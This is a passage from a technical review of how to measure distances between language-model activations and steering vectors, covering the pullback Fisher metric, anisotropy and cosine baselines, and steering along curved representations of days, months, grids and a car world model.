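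Suppose a model completes "He is my" with "father" (probability 0.63), "mother" (0.07) or "friend" (0.30). Let the token vectors be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so that the log-odds of "mother" over "father" are β·λ, where β = (−1, 1). Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to λ. Making "father" and "mother" equally likely this way gives each a probability of 0.29 and raises "friend" to 0.42. Dual steering adds a multiple of β to φ, which gives "father" and "mother" 0.35 each and leaves "friend" at 0.30. The divergence from the starting distribution is 0.29 for ordinary steering and 0.26 for dual steering.

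Park and colleagues looked for the same leakage in Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. For Gemma, they compiled more than 300 pairs of tokens that differ in one attribute, such as "maintain" and "maintains", or an English word and its French translation. For MetaCLIP-2, they used photographs and generated pictures of coloured shapes. They steered with differences between averages, computed in either set of coordinates, and compared the two methods when the target concept was equally probable under both. Dual steering better preserved the total probability of the paired tokens, as well as the distribution and ranking of everything else. When they steered Gemma from base verbs to third-person forms on a sentence ending in "build and", ordinary steering leaked probability to "to". When they steered MetaCLIP-2 from cat to dog, ordinary steering temporarily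 made a picture of both animals the top result.

Ordinary steering sometimes did nearly as well on the KL measure, mostly when it used differences between average λ vectors. The theorem's assumption about the probe also failed in practice. At the same probe score, dually steered vectors usually gave the concept a lower probability than vectors from real text did. The tests covered grammar, language and image content at the last layer, so they support using output-based geometry for steering but do not measure how far apart two goals are.

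### The pullback metric

The exact divergence has a simple form for small steps. Because the tangent matches A to first order, only the curvature matters, and

KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀ g δ, where g = Cov(γ | λ)

Here g is the Fisher information, which is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current prediction. The causal inner product also uses a covariance of token vectors, but it uses the same one for every context. With two tokens of probability p and 1 − p, g equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when their logits are equal and about 0.0025 when their logits differ by 6.

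Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend this to inner layers. Let h be an activation at some layer and let λ = f(h), where f stands for everything the later layers compute. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of λ with respect to h, so a small change δh at the inner layer changes λ by about J δh. Substituting this for δ gives

KL ≈ ½ (J δh)ᵀ g (J δh) = ½ δhᵀ G δh, with G = Jᵀ g J

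G is the pullback metric. Under it, the change δh has length √(δhᵀ G δh), which is about the square root of twice the KL divergence. Replacing h with Mh, for an invertible matrix M, changes G to M⁻ᵀ G M⁻¹ and leaves the length the same. The metric also provides the inner product needed to compare a steering vector with a probe, because it converts the displacement v into the weights Gv.

The approximation is accurate for small enough changes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared predicted with measured KL divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt across 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

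### Directions that cost nothing

G usually has a null space, the set of directions v for which vᵀGv = 0. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for the last layer, vᵀGv is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. For an inner layer, the same formula applies to the logit changes Jv. The variance is zero only if every logit changes by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. This happens when the later layers discard v, so that Jv = 0, and also when Jv is not zero but changes all the logits equally.

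Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the logit gap equals the first. At a gap of 0, G has 0.25 in its top left entry and zeros elsewhere. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 100) covers a Euclidean distance of 100 without changing the output, while moving from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the output by a divergence of 0.43. If the vectors of two goals differ only in the second coordinate, the model gives the same next-token probabilities for both, however far apart they are.

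Normalisation gives a less artificial example. In a model with RMSNorm, lengthening the final residual stream vector barely changes λ, so the vector's own direction is almost in the null space. This does not hold earlier in the network, because later blocks add their outputs to the vector, and lengthening it changes the proportions of that sum.

Exact null directions must also exist when a single output depends on many activations. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) considers the embeddings of a whole message, the vectors that enter the first layer. For a nine-token message in Qwen3-0.6B, these contain 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 numbers, but the next-token distribution depends on them only through a final vector of 1,024. At least 8,192 independent directions therefore have no first-order effect on that distribution, though some of them could still affect later tokens.

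Directions with very little effect are far more common than exact null directions. Wang and colleagues computed G exactly in GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the sensitivity, had a median of 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, the effective rank was about 3 to 6, but they could compute it only within the 50 most important directions kept by their approximation. A random displacement in 4,096 dimensions has on average about 0.1 percent of its squared length in any given set of five directions. Unless the displacement between two goal vectors lies disproportionately along the sensitive directions, its Euclidean length mostly measures differences that hardly affect the next token. Later steering experiments test whether vectors that differ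 by a null direction have the same effect.

### One activation and one prompt at a time

The null space of J can change from one activation to the next. Suppose the logit gap is h₁ + h₂². At (0, 0) its derivatives are (1, 0), so the null direction is (0, 1), yet moving along it to (0, 2) raises the gap from 0 to 4, a KL divergence of 1.33. At (0, 1) the derivatives are (1, 2), and the null direction is (2, −1). A different prompt also changes J, because attention mixes in the activations of the other tokens.

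Trained transformers seem to have this kind of uneven sensitivity. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) interpolated between activations after the first layer and found regions where the output hardly changes, separated by boundaries where it changes sharply. It found no such regions in untrained models, and the boundaries sharpened with training and model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary activations resist small perturbations, more in some directions than others. A metric measured well inside a stable region could therefore assign almost no length to a direction that soon crosses a boundary, so two goals on opposite sides of that boundary would look close when measured from either one.

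One remedy is to add up the metric's lengths over many small steps between the two vectors. Cavanagh and colleagues tried this on 200 made-up messages to a bank's chatbot, each with 50 versions that differ from it in one token. For every pair of versions, they compared several distances between the embeddings with the symmetric KL divergence between the next-token distributions. The table gives the average rank correlation within each message's versions.

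| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Pullback metric at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of the metric at both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Metric added up along the straight line | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", changing "you" to "Vous" made Qwen reply in French, the largest change in output among the 50 edits. This edit ranked second by length along the line but 32nd by Euclidean distance.

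The Euclidean result is among the most direct evidence that raw distances can fail to track outputs, but Euclidean distance might do better on goals than it did in this experiment. Cavanagh and colleagues chose replacement tokens with similar embeddings, so the versions of a message were almost equally far apart, which made them hard to rank by Euclidean distance. Two goals may differ by much more than these versions did.

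A straight line between two real inputs passes through points that correspond to no real input. In GPT-2 Small, the metric was about four times as large near the middle of the line as at its ends. This matters for goal vectors averaged over many prompts, because the model may never produce the average as an activation.

Steering can also take a model far beyond the range where the small-step formula is reliable. Wang and colleagues derived a radius within which the formula's error stays small. In small synthetic models, typical steering steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than that radius. The formula still gave almost exactly the best steering direction, but it was no longer guaranteed to give an accurate size for the divergence, which measuring a distance between goals requires.

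### From the next token to a goal

A goal shows itself over many steps, while G as defined so far covers only one token. The KL divergence of a whole reply is a sum over its tokens. If π is the steered model, π₀ the original, and y_<t the text before token t,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_t E[ KL( π(· | y_<t) ‖ π₀(· | y_<t) ) ]

where E averages over text that the steered model writes. Small differences can add up: a divergence of 0.0028 at each of 1,000 tokens comes to 2.8. Steering also changes the text that later tokens respond to, so the effect of one token on the rest of the reply matters as well. Entesari and colleagues prove that a penalty built from g at the last layer has nearly the same gradient as the divergence of the whole reply when the steering is weak and the reply has a fixed length. They make no such guarantee for strong steering.

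Even the exact divergence of a whole reply does not measure the reply's consequences. Replacing a word with a synonym can produce a large KL divergence with no practical effect. In the two-token example, moving the gap from 6 to 8 gave a divergence of only 0.003 but cut the probability of the less likely token from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 3,000. If that token starts a transfer of money, the change could matter more than any amount of rephrasing. An agent's designer could define the metric on probabilities of actions instead of tokens, which would remove differences in wording but still treat all actions alike.

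The choice of prompts is a more serious limit. If G is averaged over several prompts, a direction has zero length only if it has zero length under every one of them, so adding prompts can shrink the null space but never enlarge it. But if two goals differ only in situation B, and no sampled prompt contains B or anything that leads the model to act differently because of it, the averaged metric puts the goals at distance zero. The pullback metric then misses the kind of difference that made an internal measurement attractive. Euclidean distance might detect the difference but could not show how much it matters. Adding simulated versions of B to the prompts would help, but an auditor who can simulate B can also observe the model's behavior there directly.

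Picozzi provides some evidence that an averaged metric is useful beyond a single prompt. He computed changes to activations from four prompts for each of two objectives, truthfulness and less sycophancy, and used a metric averaged over four further prompts to limit side effects. On eight new prompts per objective, the changes moved four models in the intended direction on average. They disturbed continuations of the prompts used to compute the averaged metric about 3 to 6 times less than changes computed with the Euclidean metric did. These results make reuse across similar prompts plausible, but he did not test situations that call for a different kind of behaviour.

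### Circularity

A distance defined by outputs cannot be independent evidence that internal distances track behaviour. If G measures how much the next-token distribution changes, then a high correlation with that change mainly confirms that the calculus is correct. Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge this about their best results. Computing their length along the line takes six evaluations of the metric for each pair, the last at the edited prompt, while running the edited prompt once gives the exact change.

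The fairer test used only the metric at the original message to predict which edits would change the output most. On GPT-2 Small, this gave a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance. On Qwen3-0.6B, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.21, so the metric was barely better than Euclidean distance when it could not use the edited prompt.

The metric can still make testable predictions. Before intervening, Picozzi used it to predict how many times more side effects Euclidean steering would cause than steering with the metric. Across 3,515 measurements in 11 models, the median ratio of measured to predicted values was 0.967. The predictions were less accurate for larger interventions, with the average ratio falling from 0.92 at the smallest size to 0.76 at the largest. Experiments that steer along paths computed from the model's outputs test the idea over longer distances.

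An output-based metric can also help explain why a Euclidean distance fails, because it shows how much of the difference between two goal vectors lies in directions that affect the sampled outputs. This requires enough prompts and does not identify the goals. Picozzi notes that the metric cannot determine which behaviour is desirable or what a feature represents. It assigns the same length to a small step toward altruism and the opposite step away from it.

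Using the metric to choose a steering direction can also reintroduce some dependence on coordinates. The calculation requires inverting G, which is impossible when G has a null space, so researchers usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix. This gives null directions a length proportional to their Euclidean length. Picozzi found that changing coordinates preserved the chosen direction if he transformed the added matrix too, but altered it substantially if he reset that matrix to the identity.

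The pullback metric is most useful as a baseline when testing whether distances measure differences between goals. An experimenter could compute the pullback distance between goals on one set of prompts and measure how much behaviour diverges over long runs in different situations. If Euclidean distance still helped predict that divergence after accounting for the pullback distance, it would carry information about the goals that was not in the outputs on the original prompts.

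## How unevenly activations are spread, and what that does to cosine similarity

A transformer's activations are concentrated in a few directions, even when the prompt mentions no goal. Because of this property, called anisotropy, two unrelated activations can have a cosine similarity close to 1. Two goal vectors can therefore have a high cosine similarity for reasons unrelated to the goals.

### Measurements from GPT-2 to current models

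If activations pointed evenly in all directions, random pairs would have an average cosine of about 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, computed this average for words drawn from different sentences. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last of its 12 layers.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced average cosine similarity to individual coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term separately. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97 percent of the average cosine. These coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, also determined which pairs looked similar. After they removed a single coordinate from one layer of BERT, another early model, the new cosines explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the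 old ones. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described a more extreme pattern. They call an entry massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 entries at a layer qualified. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The massive entries occurred in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, whereas rogue dimensions affect far more tokens.

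Current models are still strongly anisotropic. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined 21 open-weight models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. The average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations exceeded 0.85 at mid-depth in every model, although XGLM-4.5B fell to 0.57 at one point in its middle layers. The table gives figures for the layer where each model's activations for ten languages overlapped most.

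| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Directions holding 98% of the variance | Entries per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 1,024 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 2,048 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 2,048 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine similarity, but their activations are spread differently. OPT's activations share a large offset from the origin and vary around it in thousands of directions. Qwen's also share an offset, but nearly all their variation lies in a plane. Subtracting the offset removes its effect on cosine similarity, but Qwen's variation is still concentrated in that plane.

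A few tokens with very long activations can produce such a plane. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the first token's activation often grows 1,000 to 10,000 times longer in the middle layers. If one activation is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, it accounts for 99.9 percent of the sample's total squared length. When the researchers stopped the first token's activation from growing in LLaMA3-8B, most of this concentration disappeared. An anisotropy figure therefore depends on whether the sample includes first tokens.

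A single very large activation can dominate a goal vector made by averaging activations over a prompt. If one activation in a 100-token prompt is 1,000 times as long as a typical one, it adds a component ten times as long as a typical activation to the average. Lu and colleagues mostly avoided this by averaging over the model's replies.

The size of the problem also depends on architecture. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared two versions of the small model Pythia-410M, one ordinary and one with learned gates in its attention layers. The largest entry was 17,536 in the ordinary version and 378 in the gated one.

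### What a shared component does to a cosine

Suppose two activations share a component s of length 10 and have goal-specific parts a and b of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Then

cos(s + a, s + b) = (100 + 0) / 101 ≈ 0.99

Removing s leaves the goal-specific parts, a and b, whose cosine is 0. If a and b were opposite, the raw cosine would still be 99/101, or 0.98, so it ranges only from 0.98 for opposite goals to 1 for identical ones. Removing s does not change the Euclidean distance between the two vectors.

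Subtracting one activation from another cancels s, so a shared component affects raw activations more than it affects difference vectors. But difference vectors can acquire a new shared component. Suppose we subtract the same neutral activation s + c from s + a and s + b, where c also has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other vectors. The results, a − c and b − c, both contain −c, so the difference vectors for two unrelated goals can have a cosine of 0.5 when they are measured against the same neutral prompt.

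Subtracting one activation from another also fails to cancel the shared part fully if that part varies. Across 100 texts, the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. That standard deviation is about ten times the length of a vector whose 4,096 entries all have the median size of 0.2, which is about 13. A difference taken at a token with a massive activation may therefore mostly reflect this one coordinate. The problem doesn't arise at the first position if every prompt starts with the same token, because the first token's activation cannot depend on later text.

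### Repairs and what they assume

Centring subtracts the average activation, computed over many inputs, from every activation. This is justified only if whatever the inputs share is irrelevant to the comparison, so the choice of inputs matters. Centring two goal vectors on their own average always gives a cosine of −1. With 20 unrelated goal vectors of equal length, it gives −0.05 for each pair. Using an average over ordinary text instead avoids this artefact.

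Centring matters less for rank order. In the example above, the raw cosine is (100 + cos θ)/101, where θ is the angle between the goal-specific parts, so it ranks pairs exactly as the centred cosine does. This requires those parts to have equal lengths. Holmström and colleagues found that centring changed a score based on nearest neighbours by only 0.003 on average.

Centring is not enough when a few directions also have very high variance. Suppose two centred activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the standard deviations of the two coordinates across ordinary text are 10 and 1. The cosine between the activations is 0.98. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Timkey and van Schijndel compared corrections by how well the resulting cosines matched human ratings of word similarity. Standardising worked best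 overall, while centring alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and of XLNet, another early model. However, a match with human ratings of words is not evidence about a model's conduct.

Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates. It replaces an activation h with Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), where μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. For vectors with 4,096 entries, Σ has more than 8 million distinct values to estimate, and the estimate has no inverse if the sample contains fewer activations than each vector has entries. Using either standardising or whitening assumes that a difference of one standard deviation is equally important whether activations vary a lot or a little in that direction. As the CLIP example showed, most of the distance between whitened activations can come from directions in which the original activations hardly vary.

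Another option is to centre the activations and then delete the highest-variance directions. This assumes that those directions are irrelevant, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that the results depend heavily on how many you delete. Standardising has the further weakness that, unlike whitening, it depends on the coordinate axes, which are arbitrary in many models.

The easiest correction is to compare the vectors' cosine similarity with that of random pairs, without changing the vectors. This cannot recover information that a dominant direction has obscured.

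### Whether the dominant dimensions matter to behaviour

Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time in the last four layers of each model and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the output. Many of these coordinates responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text.

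When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B, at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 69 percent. The later layers depend on the activations' large average values, but not on how they vary from one text to another.

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On Wikipedia articles, setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity from 7.3 to 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 6.9 to 172 in Gemma-3-4B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. They found no clear way to predict which models would fail. Replacing the massive activations with their averages was almost always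 harmless.

These results support centring activations when measuring them. Subtracting a constant from a copy of an activation doesn't affect the model, whereas deleting the same constant from a running model can ruin its performance. The variation left in that coordinate after centring seems to matter little. Both kinds of test measured average performance on ordinary text and tasks, so a coordinate that seemed unimportant in them could still affect a rare choice between goals.

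The evidence on high-variance directions is mixed. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of a sentence. At many layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and BLOOM-7.1B, probes using only the directions that hold 98 percent of the variance did no better than chance, while probes using the remaining directions were 96 to 99 percent accurate. If goals are also encoded mainly in the low-variance directions, raw distances mostly measure something other than goals, and deleting the high-variance directions would make them a better measure.

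Dominant directions can also encode a model's decision. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach et al., 2026) studied five models answering multiple-choice questions. In each model, the variance suddenly concentrated in fewer directions at about the layer where activations separated into clusters by answer. Across this transition in Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of answers decoded directly from the activations rose from 33 to 96 percent on one set of questions. Preventing the concentration disrupted the clusters and significantly reduced the models' accuracy.

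The conflict may come from which tokens were sampled. Holmström and colleagues pooled tokens from whole sentences, where position and punctuation can account for most of the variance. Coskun and colleagues used only the last token of each question, where the model is about to choose. Whitening goal vectors with statistics from the goal prompts themselves could therefore shrink the direction that separates the goals, so it is safer to use statistics from ordinary text.

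### The dispute over the cause

An older explanation for high average cosine similarity is that training repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction, away from the contexts where those tokens do not occur. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports high average cosines in models where this explanation should not apply, including models that read and predict single characters or bytes, speech models and most of the image transformers tested. Even an untrained transformer block made its inputs slightly more alike.

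One proposed cause of the uneven spread is attention itself. Adding the same vector to every input of an untrained transformer block made its attention sharper (concentrated on fewer tokens). In checkpoints from BERT's training, average queries and keys drifted along a common line as attention sharpened. Training may favour sharp attention and give activations a shared offset as a side effect.

Self-attention does not always produce anisotropy. Machina and Mercer (2024) found transformers without it, and the image transformer MiT was an exception among the models that Godey and colleagues tested. Models without self-attention can also be anisotropic. Ethayarajh found anisotropy in ELMo, and *Lost in State Space* (2026) reported an average cosine of 0.9999 between Mamba's final internal states for ten unrelated sentences. Averaging the same model's token outputs instead gave 0.45.

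*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less between checkpoints than those of rare ones. It also reports that training gradients were unusually strong along a few directions recovered from the activations, which could amplify those directions. Attention and token frequency may both contribute to the uneven spread. When comparing goals, the exceptions matter more than the cause, because they mean a baseline measured in one model or layer does not carry over to another.

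### Reading a cosine against its baseline

Suppose an experimenter reports a cosine of 0.95 between the activations for two goals. If random pairs at that layer average 0.99, the two are less alike than a random pair, as Ethayarajh pointed out for words. If random pairs average 0.30, they are much more alike. Ethayarajh subtracted the baseline, but when the baseline is 0.99, even identical vectors then score only 0.01. Dividing by the available range corrects this:

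(c − b) / (1 − b)

Here c is the reported cosine and b is the baseline. In the example with a shared component of length 10, this formula recovers the cosine between the goal-specific parts exactly. When the baseline is high, c must be reported precisely. With b = 0.9901, a reported "0.99" could mean any value from 0.985 to 0.995, which corresponds to a goal-specific cosine between about −0.5 and 0.5. Centring the vectors before computing the cosine is better because it does not require equal lengths.

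The random vectors must be built the same way as the goal vectors. If each goal vector is an average over 100 activations, the unrelated parts shrink to about a tenth of their length, and the baseline in the example rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. Judging the similarity between such averages against a baseline from single activations would make any two goals look alike. For differences of averages, the experimenter can get a baseline by shuffling the labels of the examples and recomputing the vectors many times. If both goals use the same neutral examples, the shuffled versions should share them too, so that the baseline includes the cosine similarity of 0.5 that this sharing can produce.

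How much baseline cosines vary matters as well as their average. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured cosines between the vectors that neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream, using different tokens for each layer. The average was about −0.004 and the standard deviation was 0.033, twice the 0.016 expected for evenly spread directions in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore less than two measured standard deviations from zero, although it would be more than three away if the directions were evenly spread.

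A second reference point is the cosine between two vectors for the same goal, built from separate halves of the data or from differently worded prompts. If vectors for unrelated goals have an average cosine of 0.02 and two vectors for the same goal reach only 0.65, a cosine of 0.60 between different goals means the method barely distinguishes them.

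## Steering experiments on curved representations

Centring and baselines correct for the way activations crowd together, but the corrected distances are still measured in a straight line. If a network arranges related activations along a curve, the straight line between two of them leaves the curve, and two points can be close in the surrounding space but far apart along the curve. Experimenters can compare the two routes by steering an activation along each one and recording how the output changes. The main experiments of this kind have used answers, numerical estimates and positions, not goals.

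### Circles for days and months

Many methods for interpreting networks treat a feature, a property that the network represents, as a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but a circle does not, because its points satisfy x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values of y.

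They used a sparse autoencoder to find such features. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. They grouped directions with high cosine similarity and plotted the activations rebuilt from each group. In GPT-2, three groups represented the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

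Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles, which represent the days of the week. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama answered 29. Engels and colleagues moved the named day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to use it for this task.

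If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 2π/7 ≈ 0.90 apart along the arc and 2 sin(π/7) ≈ 0.87 apart in a straight line. Monday and Thursday are 2.69 apart along the arc and 1.95 apart in a straight line. Measured along the arc, Thursday is therefore 3 times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but in a straight line it is only about 2.25 times as far.

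Straight-line distance still ranks pairs of days in the same order as distance around the circle, because a longer arc (up to half the circumference) always has a longer chord. The ranking fails when a curve bends back on itself, as in a horseshoe, whose two ends are farthest apart along the curve but may be closest in a straight line. Even on a circle, a straight path between two days passes through points where no day lies. If the circle has radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from the centre.

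### When length along a curve measures relatedness

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which the length along such a curve, or manifold, reproduces distances between the things it represents. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as dates and the number of days separating them. They assume that values and directions in activation space correspond one to one and continuously. They also assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on d:

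cos = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2(1 − cos). Since g(0) = 1, this is about −2g′(0)d² when d is small, so a short step has a length of about √(−2g′(0)) · d. Adding up many short steps gives their theorem:

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path through the values

The constant is the same everywhere on the curve, so distances along the curve are proportional to distances between values. The assumption does not determine the cosine for distant values, and the straight-line distance between them can be misleading. In GPT-2 small, the order of the years along their curve matched calendar order with a Spearman correlation above 0.99.

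Modell and colleagues suggest that networks bend these curves because each layer reads activations through linear operations. If a value z lies along a straight line, every linear readout rises steadily with z, falls steadily or stays constant. Adding a coordinate for z² allows a linear readout that peaks at an intermediate value of z. The bends may therefore reflect what later layers compute, in which case the straight-line distance between two widely separated values would partly depend on those computations.

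### Matching curves in activations and outputs

The theorem relates activations to the values they represent, but it doesn't establish whether either distance predicts what the model does. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it which day comes a given number of days after another, along with similar questions about months, letters and ages, and recorded the layer 28 activation at the position just before the answer. They projected the activations onto the 64 directions of greatest variance, averaged them over prompts with the same correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

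They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For the weekday questions, each output consisted of a probability for each day and one for everything else, and they compared outputs by Hellinger distance. They then correlated distances along the output curve with both the geodesic distances between activations, measured along the activation curve, and the straight-line distances between the same activations. The table gives Pearson correlations, which are 1 for an exactly linear relation with a positive slope. It includes two learned graphs and a video model, described below.

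| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 9 × 9 cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Car position | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The straight-line results vary widely. An evenly spaced flat circle would give a correlation of about 0.98, so the 0.89 for weekdays suggests that the loop is uneven or bends through other dimensions. Modell and colleagues saw such bending in Mistral 7B, where the circles of days and months bend into a third dimension that a flat plot doesn't show.

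The highest correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the true order when they fitted the activation curve. Distance along a curve is a sum of steps, and sums over many steps in the same order correlate strongly even if the individual steps do not match. Suppose the steps between 91 successive ages alternate 1, 2, 1, 2 along the activation curve and 2, 1, 2, 1 along the output curve. The two distances have a correlation of −1 over neighbouring ages but above 0.999 over all pairs. The results for weekdays and months are better evidence because their order came from the activations' positions around a loop.

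The output distance also differs from behavioural divergence, which compares two outputs directly. Suppose the model gives the correct day a probability of 0.94 and each neighbouring day 0.03. The Hellinger distance between two outputs is then 0.81 if their correct answers are one day apart, 0.98 if they are two days apart and 1 if they are three days apart. Distance along the output curve keeps growing, and at three days it is about three times the one-day distance. This puts the straight line through activation space at a disadvantage, because the test compares its length with a distance measured along a curve. A straight line might do better against the direct Hellinger distance, which also levels off. Distance along the curve may still be the better measure of consequences, since arriving three days late is usually worse than arriving one day late, but that judgement is based on the calendar,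 not the output probabilities.

### Steering along the curve and across it

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested whether the curve affects the output, which correlations cannot show. They replaced the activation at layer 28 with each of 50 points on a path between two answers, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved through the answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than any single answer.

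They measured how unnatural a route's outputs were by their distance from the output curve. For an output p and the nearest point q on that curve, this distance is

−ln Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 when p lies on the curve. They summed it over the route and called the total energy. Straight routes had on average 2.8 times the energy of curved ones.

In the reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a route along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting the search from a straight line. This procedure is closely related to the pullback metric. They compared the resulting path with the activation curve using R², which is 1 if the path lies exactly on the curve and falls as the path's distance from the curve grows relative to its own spread.

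| Task | Energy, curved route | Energy, straight route | R², path found from outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search did not use the activation curve's shape, so its movement toward the curve is good evidence that the curve matters to the output. The match is only partial, especially for ages. Many activations can produce nearly the same output, so the search can match the outputs without returning to the activations that occur naturally.

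The energy comparison has a flaw. In straight-line steering, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages. In curved steering, they replaced only its components in the 64 main directions and kept the rest from the original prompt. Some of the straight route's unnatural outputs may therefore come from erasing information about the prompt rather than from the shape of the route. Repeating the straight-line experiment within the same 64 directions would separate the two effects.

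### Learned grids and a moving car

The model could have learned the order of days and ages in training, so Wurgaft and colleagues also tested an order it could not have learned there. They assigned arbitrary nouns to the points of a grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk of 2,048 nouns in which each noun was a neighbour of the last. The model learned from the walk to predict neighbouring nouns. Steering along a surface fitted to the activations moved the predicted location horizontally or vertically with little change in the other coordinate, while steering along a straight line again caused jumps. The straight-line correlation of 0.90 on the 5 × 5 grid is the highest in the table, so straight-line distance loses less accuracy on a gently curved surface.

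The car comes from Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The network was a world model, which predicts the next video frame from the previous frame and an action. It did not choose actions or pursue a goal. Its activations for different car positions form a curve that nearly closes, so positions near the wall at one end of the track have similar activations to positions near the goal at the other end. This explains the correlation of 0.06.

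In the test behind that figure, two nearby activations necessarily get similar "output" probabilities, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the probability of each position from the distance between the activation and the average activation for that position. Straight-line distance fails only because the test measures output distance along the curve. The frames that the network drew are more independent evidence. Along the straight route, the car appeared blurred or in an ambiguous place and then jumped to its destination, while along the curve it moved smoothly up the hill.

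### Earlier layers

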